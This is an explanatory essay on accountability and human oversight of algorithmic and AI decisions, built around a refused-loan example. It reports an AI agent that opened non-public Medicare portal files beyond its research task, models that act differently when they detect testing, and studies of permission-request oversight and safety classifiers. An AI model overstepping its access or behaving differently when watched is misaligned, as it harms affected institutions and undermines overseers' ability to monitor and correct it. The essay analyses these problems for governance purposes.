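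A second objection is that people will game the rules. An applicant who learns that 2,630 euros would have been enough might submit a forged payslip next time. The risk is modest for a bank that checks payslips, and the letter reveals only how her own score would change, not the whole model. The objection is stronger for spam, because a platform that explains exactly how it detects spammers helps them avoid detection. It makes sense to give such details to a regulator but not to the user. Organisations can also game disclosure by choosing the least informative answer that is still true. An outside comparison, like the one between the database and the platforms' own totals, is a better remedy than another compulsory field.

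Companies also object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, although the court could not verify its secret method. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and ruled that a score must not determine a sentence. In the preprint *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that requiring disclosure would solve most of this problem because the program is simple enough for any trained statistician to assess. The CJEU's solution of showing secrets to an authority or a court instead of publishing them answers most of the companies' objection, provided that the authority has staff who can assess the material.

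Rost is less hopeful about the most capable AI models. Some can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model and its training records may not reveal how it will act in use. That would undermine the third premise, though the problem hardly arises for a loan-scoring model. Rost compared only six governance arrangements, was the only person to rate them, and acknowledges that the pattern might reflect weak institutions as much as capable models.

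The fourth premise is the most likely to fail. CK had an enforceable court ruling in 2019 and was still waiting for an explanation when the CJEU ruled in 2025. Disclosure worked better where people also had a way to get the decision reversed. Under the DSA, users can appeal to the platform, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of 165 million such appeals, or about 50 million decisions, in two years. These figures don't show how much the statements of reasons contributed, since users can appeal without reading them, and people with good grounds are probably more likely to appeal. The refused applicant is in a stronger position than most of those users because her payslip proves the mistake, but she still has to reach someone at the bank with the power to act on it.

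## Accountability when many parties contribute

Even if the applicant finds someone at the bank who can reverse the refusal, that will not settle who is accountable for it. The bank used the income figure that the vendor sent. The vendor never saw the loan application, and the managers who set the cut-off never saw the payslip, so each of them can truthfully say that someone else contributed to the refusal.

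### Actor, forum, account and consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a duty to explain and justify one's conduct. His definition has four parts: an actor that owes an explanation; a forum (a person or body) entitled to ask for it; an account of what the actor did and why, which the forum can question and judge; and possible consequences for the actor. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that these consequences can be good as well as bad.

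A refusal letter does not meet this definition because it gives the applicant no chance to ask questions. The applicant becomes a forum if the head of lending has to hear her complaint, but a weak one, because all she can do to the bank is take her business elsewhere. A court that can order compensation is a stronger forum. The bank also answers to others, such as the data protection authority.

Responsibility, liability and blame are related to accountability but distinct from it. Responsibility often means being in charge of something. A head of lending, for example, is responsible for accurate decisions whether or not anyone asks her about one. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, sometimes even when the party was not at fault. Blame is the judgement that somebody did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes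 that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that a focus on who must pay leaves out answerability.

The four can fall on different people. The bank might have to compensate the applicant even if none of its staff did anything wrong. A vendor's engineer who skipped a test may deserve blame but have to answer only to her own manager. The case officer may have to explain to an auditor why she confirmed the decision, and turn out to be blameless.

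When the actor is an organisation, the forum has to decide whom to question. It can treat the organisation as one body, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below, hold all members jointly answerable, or ask each person about their own part. Fining the whole organisation is simplest, but the people who made the mistake may never notice the fine. Asking each person about their own part is fairer but requires much better records.

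Some rules require organisations to allocate responsibility in advance. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models requires a provider to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. A company can do this because its management has authority over everyone involved, but when a bank, a credit bureau and a software vendor all contribute to a decision, nobody has authority over all three.

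### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that arise when organisations hand important tasks to computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) took them up again a quarter of a century later. All four fit the refused loan:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to attribute it to any of them. Six components and three organisations produced the refusal.
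- Bugs: developers present errors as an unavoidable feature of software. The vendor might reply that every payslip reader makes mistakes.
- The computer as scapegoat: people shift the blame to the machine. The bank's letter might say that "the system" declined the application.
- Ownership without liability: companies own software and profit from it while refusing to answer for the harm it does. The vendor's standard terms might exclude any claim over a wrong reading.

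Nissenbaum's main example of many hands was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. The software had faults, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and it was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. With so many failures, it is at least as plausible that several people were each at fault for a different thing as that no one in particular was at fault.

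Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs harder to rebut, because developers expect a certain error rate and often publish it. If the vendor told the bank that its reader gets 1% of payslips wrong, the bank accepted that risk when it signed the contract. But the bank did not accept an unannounced change of model. The vendor should therefore account for the decision to change the model and the tests that came before it, as well as for the single misread payslip.

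Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for some kinds of software, which would make producers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Producers would then gain little from arguing about whose fault a bug was. The drawback is that a vendor could pay the applicant without ever explaining what happened.

### Supply chains that separate knowledge from power

Nissenbaum was thinking mainly of many people working on one product. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, describes a more scattered arrangement, in which separate companies supply data, models and computing as ongoing services and the outcome depends on all of them working together. Each company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone further away. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon",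 which for the bank lies at the vendor and the credit bureau.

The way engineers divide up software has a similar effect. They build it in modules, parts that others can use without knowing what is inside, so a programmer can write a payslip reader without learning anything about lending. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not regard the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as within their power, abilities or job, and assumed that somebody earlier or later in the chain would deal with them. Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that it can come from the way the work is organised rather than from indifference.

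In the loan process, the parties' knowledge and powers match badly:

| Party | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | That it replaced the model, and how the new one did in tests | The payslip reader, for all its customers |
| Credit bureau | Which lender reported each entry, and when | The entries in the applicant's credit history |
| Bank | The score, the cut-off and the refusal | The decision, the cut-off and its choice of suppliers |
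| Case officer | What is on her screen | This one refusal |
| Applicant | Her real income and what she has repaid | Nothing directly |

The applicant can immediately see that the income is wrong but cannot correct it. The vendor, which could fix the reader for everyone, never learns that anyone lost a loan. No party can give the whole explanation from its own files.

Maranke Wieringa's 2020 literature review, quoted in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021), distinguishes accounts of a whole system from accounts of particular aspects of it. The bank chose the suppliers and made the decision, so it should owe the applicant an account of the whole process. The vendor and the bureau should owe the bank an account of their own parts. The bank can then no longer send her from one company to the next, although it will have to pay for contracts that let it demand those partial accounts.

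Accountability is harder to establish when AI agents hand work to other agents. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues that decisions, evidence and responsibility scatter when agents delegate across company boundaries. He judges that a rules engine can fill five of the six groups of fields in his decision schema, while a system of agents cannot fully fill any. He derived these ratings by analysis and did not test them on running systems. They are best read as a list of what contracts between companies that use agents need to cover, above all whose authority each agent was acting on.

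### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of the actions of learning machines, and that better contracts cannot solve this problem. He called it the responsibility gap. His argument has four premises, and each is open to a serious objection.

Matthias assumes that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over it. But people also answer for risks they knowingly take. Someone who lets an aggressive dog off its lead doesn't control whom it bites, but few would excuse her for that reason. The vendor could not foresee this particular misreading, but it knew it was replacing a model that thousands of loan applications depended on.

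He then claims that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour, even in principle, because it keeps changing its own rules through experience. But with many commercial systems, the vendor trains a model, freezes it and releases it. The payslip reader changed only because the vendor replaced it. People can also measure how often outputs are wrong without predicting each one. These objections are weaker for agents, which choose their own next steps and meet situations that nobody tested.

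Matthias next concludes that no human being has enough control to be responsible. He considers people one at a time, but an organisation can have control that none of its members has. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objected in 2015 that such a gap depends on what people decide about responsibility as they develop the technology, and doesn't follow from the technology itself. At the bank, no one controlled the payslip reader because no one had the job of testing it.

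His remaining premise is that the machine cannot be responsible either. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders suggested in 2004 that an artificial agent can be accountable for harm without being responsible for it, and that people can respond by modifying or deleting it. In Bovens's sense, though, accountability requires an actor that can justify its conduct to others and has something to lose. A bank that announced it had deleted the payslip reader as punishment would be using the computer as a scapegoat.

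The argument is most convincing about blame. Even if a vendor tests an agent well, the agent may do something harmful that no one could have expected, and it is quite possible that nobody deserves blame. People can still hold the vendor accountable, since a forum can make it explain its tests and the law can make it pay compensation.

### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

Sometimes responsibility falls too easily on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

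On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the software was driving and, to reduce false alarms, had built in a one-second delay before the software could brake hard. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact.

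The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted Arizona's oversight of automated vehicle tests. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

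Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Elish's term fits the legal outcome better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. Her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But a company that puts one person in a car that mostly drives itself, night after night, can expect her attention to drift. Uber made that choice, and it had much more power than Vasquez to prevent the next crash.

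Which party appears to have caused the death depends partly on how one draws the events. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* offers three causal diagrams of the crash. In one the driver could steer the car directly, in another she could act only through the software, and in the third she had no influence, so she could not be accountable. The article also gives two formulas for when the car changes its path:

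path changes = brake or software or driver

path changes = (brake and software) or driver

At Tempe, the driver, the software and the emergency brake all failed to act in time. Under the formula with only "or", any one of them could have saved Herzberg, so each failure made a difference. Under the formula with "and", the driver could still have saved her alone, but the software and the brake could have done so only together. A simple test of causation therefore picks out only the driver, Vasquez, and excuses each of the other two failures because the other also occurred.

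### Why a full trace does not identify a cause

Even with a complete trace of what happened, an investigator needs to know what would have happened without a suspected cause to say that it led to the refusal, and no record contains that. The usual legal test is whether the outcome would have been different without the suspected cause. This test works when the misread income is the only mistake, because the correct figure takes the score past the cut-off of 0.45.

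Suppose the credit bureau has made a mistake too, and still lists an old default, a failure to repay a loan, that it should have deleted years ago. The bank can recompute the score for every combination:

| Income used | Old default on file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | 0.32 | Refusal |
| 3,200 | Yes (wrong) | 0.43 | Refusal |
| 2,300 (wrong) | No | 0.41 | Refusal |
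| 3,200 | No | 0.52 | Approval |

Correcting only the income or only the default still leads to a refusal, so by the but-for test neither error caused it. The vendor can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been refused anyway because of the default, the bureau can say the same about her income, and a perfect trace would support both claims.

The same test does pick out people who made neither mistake. The case officer's confirmation meets the test, because the applicant would have had her loan if the officer had overruled the proposal. The managers' choice of cut-off also meets it, because a cut-off of 0.30 would have let her through. An investigation that looks for a single cause can therefore settle on the officer, much as the formula with "and" picks out Vasquez.

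Richard Wright set out a better legal test for such cases in 1985. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to bring about the outcome. The wrong income, the correct facts and the cut-off were together enough for a refusal, and the others would not have been enough without the wrong income. The same is true of the default. Both errors therefore count as causes, and each company has an error to explain.

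Another approach divides the effect between the errors with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Whichever error comes first turns the approval into a refusal and the other adds nothing, so each gets half of the refusal. Measured on the score, the income error accounts for 0.11 of the 0.20 she lost and the default for 0.09. These should not be read as shares of blame, because the calculation leaves out whether the vendor hid its change or the bureau had ignored her letters.

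### Replaying a case with one step changed

The bank could fill in that table because its scoring model and rules engine always return the same result for the same input. More generally, an investigator can restore a system to its state just before a chosen step, change that step, rerun everything after it and compare the outcomes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a single-author preprint, develops this method for AI agents. The investigator can make the agent take a different action, alter what a tool returned, edit the earlier conversation, swap the model, or have the agent make the decision again with nothing changed.

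Language models complicate this because their output varies from run to run. Shah points out that the output of hosted models can vary even at their most predictable setting, partly because it depends on which other requests the provider's machines process at the same time. Suppose the vendor's model misreads this payslip in seven runs out of ten. Even with the same scan, five more runs would have an 83% chance of producing at least one correct reading (1 − 0.7⁵). If an engineer suspects a blurry scan, uploads a sharper one and gets the correct figure of 3,200, that one result doesn't show that the blur caused the error. She has to run both scans many times and compare how often each is misread.

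Chance can also make a harmless step look like a cause of the wrong decision. Suppose the misread income is the only error, and the engineer reruns the unchanged case from the arrival of the application form. The payslip reader also runs again, and about three in ten reruns end in approval, which makes the form look partly to blame. Shah proposes choosing the latest step at which a fresh attempt still changes the result by more than chance would explain. Here that step is the payslip reading, since rerunning the scoring model on 2,300 always gives 0.41.

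Shah's rule finds only one step, so he uses Shapley values for failures that involve several. In his test case, the failure happens only if two steps both go wrong, unlike the loan with two errors, where either is enough. His program gave the two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step almost nothing, which is close to the right answer. He built these cases himself so that he would know the answer, and he leaves out tools with real side effects. A bank that replayed a refusal would have to avoid sending a second letter, and it would need the vendor to still have the model that misread the payslip.

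### How well software finds the step at fault

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried asking a language model to read the record and identify what caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent AI systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own first answers.

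They looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. The loan case with two errors has no decisive error, because correcting either one alone would not have gotten the applicant her loan.

Zhang and colleagues had a model look for the mistake in a record by reading the whole record at once, by reading it one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best average scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for identifying the step. In the shorter runs, picking a step at random would have been right 19% of the time, more often than the model was when it read the whole record at once. These results come mostly from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, so they are out of date as a measure of what models can do.

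*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the right agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the right step in 52.7%. The method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards through that map. A newer model accounts for only part of the gain, since reading everything at once with the same model, GLM-5.2, found the right step in 17.9% of cases. Deng and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and even their best result is wrong about the step nearly half the time.

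High scores on some newer benchmarks may mean less than they seem to. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, contains failures that researchers created by inserting an error into a run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at each step separately and cannot compare it with the others. In two of the systems it still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps, because the inserted errors are recognisable from their wording. Judges trained on one of these systems' labels scored almost perfectly, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added further reasoning after the error. Models without such training lost at most nine points, so the problem mostly affects trained judges. The audit did not cover the original Who&When.

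The labels may also be too simple. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked 289 failed runs and disagreed about which steps were at fault in up to about 60% of cases. They disagreed partly because they had different views of what the agents should have done. An expert who expects agents to search the web first will find a different mistake from one who is happy for them to start by writing code. *ReCast* (2026) adds that a step without the label may still contain errors.

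*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a diagnosis works, without using labels. The researchers collected 62 failures by AI agents doing simulated office work for an online shop. A model reads the record of a failure and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent try to finish the job five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. The comparison matters because 27.7% of reruns succeeded when the researchers simply replayed the original action at a random step.

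The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but after correction for the number of comparisons, the results don't reliably separate any of the models. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. One case shows why searching for a single culprit can mislead. Nine models proposed rewriting an email at step 43, which worked in four or five of five reruns. Two others proposed looking up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five. As Canale and Soulis acknowledge, a repair can succeed at a step other than the one where things first went wrong.

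The bank could use such a tool to shorten the list of steps a person has to check, as long as the person still checks those that remain. The tool would be a poor basis for deciding which company has to compensate the applicant, because a repair shows only where somebody could have stepped in. Whether they should have depends on their duties, which are written in contracts and job descriptions.

### The Medicare portal

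A recent case in Australia tested accountability between organisations that had no contract with each other. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running in an internal test opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. OpenAI says the information it accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

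The documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which the government later tabled in parliament, show how long the incident took to reach the government and the public. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the problem on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public a few days later.

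Several accounts were due, and OpenAI owed only some of them.

| Actor | Forum | Account given | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Services Australia | Email of 10 September, later calls | Loss of trust and access |
| OpenAI | Parliament's committee on AI | Testimony on 6 October | Public criticism, new laws |
| OpenAI | Government taskforce | Technical information for the investigation | Referral to the police |
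| Services Australia | Minister for Government Services | Briefings from 17 September | New instructions, a replacement for the portal |
| Government | Parliament and the public | Announcement, then the tabled documents | Political damage |

The agent does not appear in the table. OpenAI's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend" comes close to using the computer as a scapegoat, but the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his testimony with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

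Kwon said the delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That reason has some merit, since the review covered billions of runs and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But only Services Australia could take the portal offline, and it could not do so while OpenAI was still checking. Kwon conceded at the hearing that giving partial information early is better, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

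The government's own record was mixed. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay, but the news took nine days to reach his office after arriving in the agency's inbox. The agency's security chief said in a text message that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. There can be good reasons for silence while staff repair a system, but the agency, which should have been questioning OpenAI on the public's behalf, also had its own reason to keep the matter quiet. Outsiders know about the message because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents.

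The consequences were still undecided after the hearing. The taskforce was considering whether anyone had committed an offence, and the government was considering a duty to report security incidents involving AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. So at the time of the breach, those holding OpenAI to account depended on the company to tell them about it. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will also look at why the government's systems missed it.

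Once Services Australia had the email, it could search its own server logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Any that have already deleted their logs from the period will have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened.

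## Human oversight: when a reviewer can change the outcome

The case officer was the last person who could have stopped the refusal before the letter went out, and she had at most three minutes to do it. Courts and regulators act months or years later. Whether someone in her position can change an outcome depends on what the bank asks her to do, what it shows her and how many files are waiting.

### Three forms of oversight

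An organisation can arrange human oversight in three ways:

- Approving each decision. Nothing takes effect until a person agrees, which engineers call having a human "in the loop".
- Monitoring with the power to step in. The system acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt it, which makes her a human "on the loop".
- Setting limits in advance. People decide beforehand what the system may do alone and which cases it must hand over.

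These arrangements catch different mistakes. An officer who approves each refusal sees one applicant and could notice one wrong income. A manager who watches daily totals would not notice that applicant, but might see that the average income read from payslips had dropped in the week the vendor changed its model. A limit on the software could have stopped the case without anyone watching. If the bank had asked applicants to type in their monthly income and barred the software from proposing a refusal whenever the payslip reading differed by more than 10%, the gap between 3,200 and 2,300 would have sent her file to a person.

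Approval takes staff time on every file, monitoring reveals a problem only after many files have gone wrong, and a limit guards only against errors that someone foresaw. A bank can combine all three.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

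Causal power means that the officer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work doesn't count, and neither does a right to object in a workplace that ignores her objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An unattractive option still counts. Suppose she can override the system's decision, but only with a manager's signature that takes a day to get. She can still change the outcome for this applicant, however inconvenient that is, but she has no power over the payslip reader.

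A reviewer has epistemic access if she knows enough to recognise a risk and what would avert it, even if her knowledge is imperfect. If her screen shows only an income of 2,300, a score of 0.41 and a cut-off of 0.45, she lacks it, because the three numbers are consistent with each other and she can't tell from them whether the income is wrong. If the payslip is beside them, she has what she needs, provided she looks at it.

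Self-control means that she can choose any available course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles who has so little to do that her attention inevitably drifts. The officer is busier, but she has a similar problem because almost every proposal she sees is correct.

Fitting intentions are the hardest to check. A conscientious bank officer may still feel pressure not to override the AI, because the bank counts the files she clears and asks for a reason only when she overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to report an override may avoid overriding when they doubt they could justify it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on how to organise jobs, argues that more satisfying work could make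 good intentions more likely.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the conditions of power, knowledge and self-control together make up moral responsibility. An officer who could not see the payslip is therefore not morally responsible for missing the error, even though her staff code is on the record, and it would be a mistake to blame her because she was the nearest human. People seem to see their own position the same way. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a choice. The result concerns how people felt, not how many crashes they prevented.

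Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. As a result, a bank can go through the list, see that the payslip is on the screen and conclude that its officers are effective. To find out whether they are, it has to measure whether they notice a wrong figure.

### Review as error detection

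Suppose three officers review all 1,000 of the day's proposals, 20 of which are wrong. The officers flag 60% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right proposals | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong proposals that the officers flag, here 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of right proposals that they flag, here 10%. Psychologists combine the two into a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which describes how well someone can tell the two kinds of case apart:

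d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The measure assumes that every file arouses some suspicion in the officer, which varies around a low average for right proposals and a higher average for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. An officer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. Catching 90% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate would take a d′ of about 2.6.

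The officers also have a threshold, the degree of suspicion at which they flag a file. With the same d′, a different threshold gives a different result:

| Threshold | Errors caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| High: officers flag only very suspicious files | 6 | 20 |
| As in the example | 12 | 98 |
| Low: officers flag anything slightly odd | 16 | 239 |

A memo that tells officers to be more careful lowers the threshold, so they catch four more errors but raise 141 more false alarms. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, the bank has to raise d′, the officers' ability to tell errors from correct cases, for instance by showing the payslip next to the income or by allowing more time.

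Only 12 of the 110 flags, about one in nine, are justified. If the officers reversed every proposal they flagged, they would correct 12 errors and create 98 new ones, leaving 106 wrong decisions that day instead of 20. Each flagged file therefore needs a slower second look.

The bank may not have time for that. Three officers who work eight hours each without a break have 86,400 seconds in total, or about 86 seconds per file. If the second look takes ten minutes, the 110 flagged files take 66,000 seconds, which leaves about 20 seconds for the first look at each of the 1,000 files. A hit rate of 60% would be optimistic at that speed.

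Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes it worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because people can then rationally turn their attention elsewhere. After a long spell without bad consequences, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The officers see 49 right proposals for every wrong one, so some may become more reluctant to flag anything, which raises their threshold, while others may stop opening the payslip, which lowers their d′.

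The bank cannot detect either problem from the number of overrides alone. An officer who flagged 110 files at random would look as vigilant as the officers in the example but would catch about two errors instead of twelve.

### What experiments have found

The largest summary of the evidence, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

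The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

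Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, an officer who reassesses whole loan applications in 86 seconds is like the people judging hotel reviews, because proposals that are right 98% of the time are hard to improve on. She may still be better than the software at reading a single payslip. The explanations and confidence scores that vendors often offer reviewers made no significant difference on average.

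Results varied widely around these averages, and most of the experiments ran on researchers' own platforms, with participants ranging from doctors to students and online workers. The experiments also measured overall performance, but an overseer who prevents the worst mistakes might be worth having even if accuracy falls slightly. The AI they tested was older than today's models. If the pattern still holds, better models will have increased the number of tasks where giving a person the final say makes the result worse.

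Later research has looked more directly at whether overseers notice a faulty system. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some got advice from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from a generic one that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

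Automation bias seems not to explain this result, because an early account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, reported that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. Together, the two accounts suggest that participants rejected some of the advice, but at the same rate whether or not the AI discriminated. An overseer who rejects good and bad advice at the same rate has a d′ of zero. The advice did have some effect, since the EU Policy Lab (2025) found that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions without eliminating it.

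Participants in another experiment did follow the AI. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, researchers showed people résumés of equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

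A reviewer could not have flagged any single choice in that experiment as an error, because the candidates were equally qualified. The discrimination appears only when somebody counts choices across many candidates. Approving decisions one at a time is therefore the wrong form of oversight for this problem, and a manager who monitors the totals is much more likely to find it.

### Approval without reading

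Newer evidence on approvals comes from AI agents, which can ask for permission dozens of times in a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

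Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. At some point, 62% of users had turned the requests off or told the program not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests disabled. By contrast, when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39%. That may be because plans are rarer and easier to understand, although people also reject a plan when they want something else.

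A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also tested the same commands on its "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks the requests.

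| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester who reviewed only the commands the classifier had let through would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, raising the share of all dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and small-team customers in August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The article also omits how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands, so readers cannot calculate d′ for either. If the testers refused harmless requests as rarely as ordinary users refuse requests (3%), their d′ would be about 0.8, roughly half that of the loan officers in the example. That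 estimate mixes two different groups, but even with a much higher d′ the testers would miss most dangerous commands.

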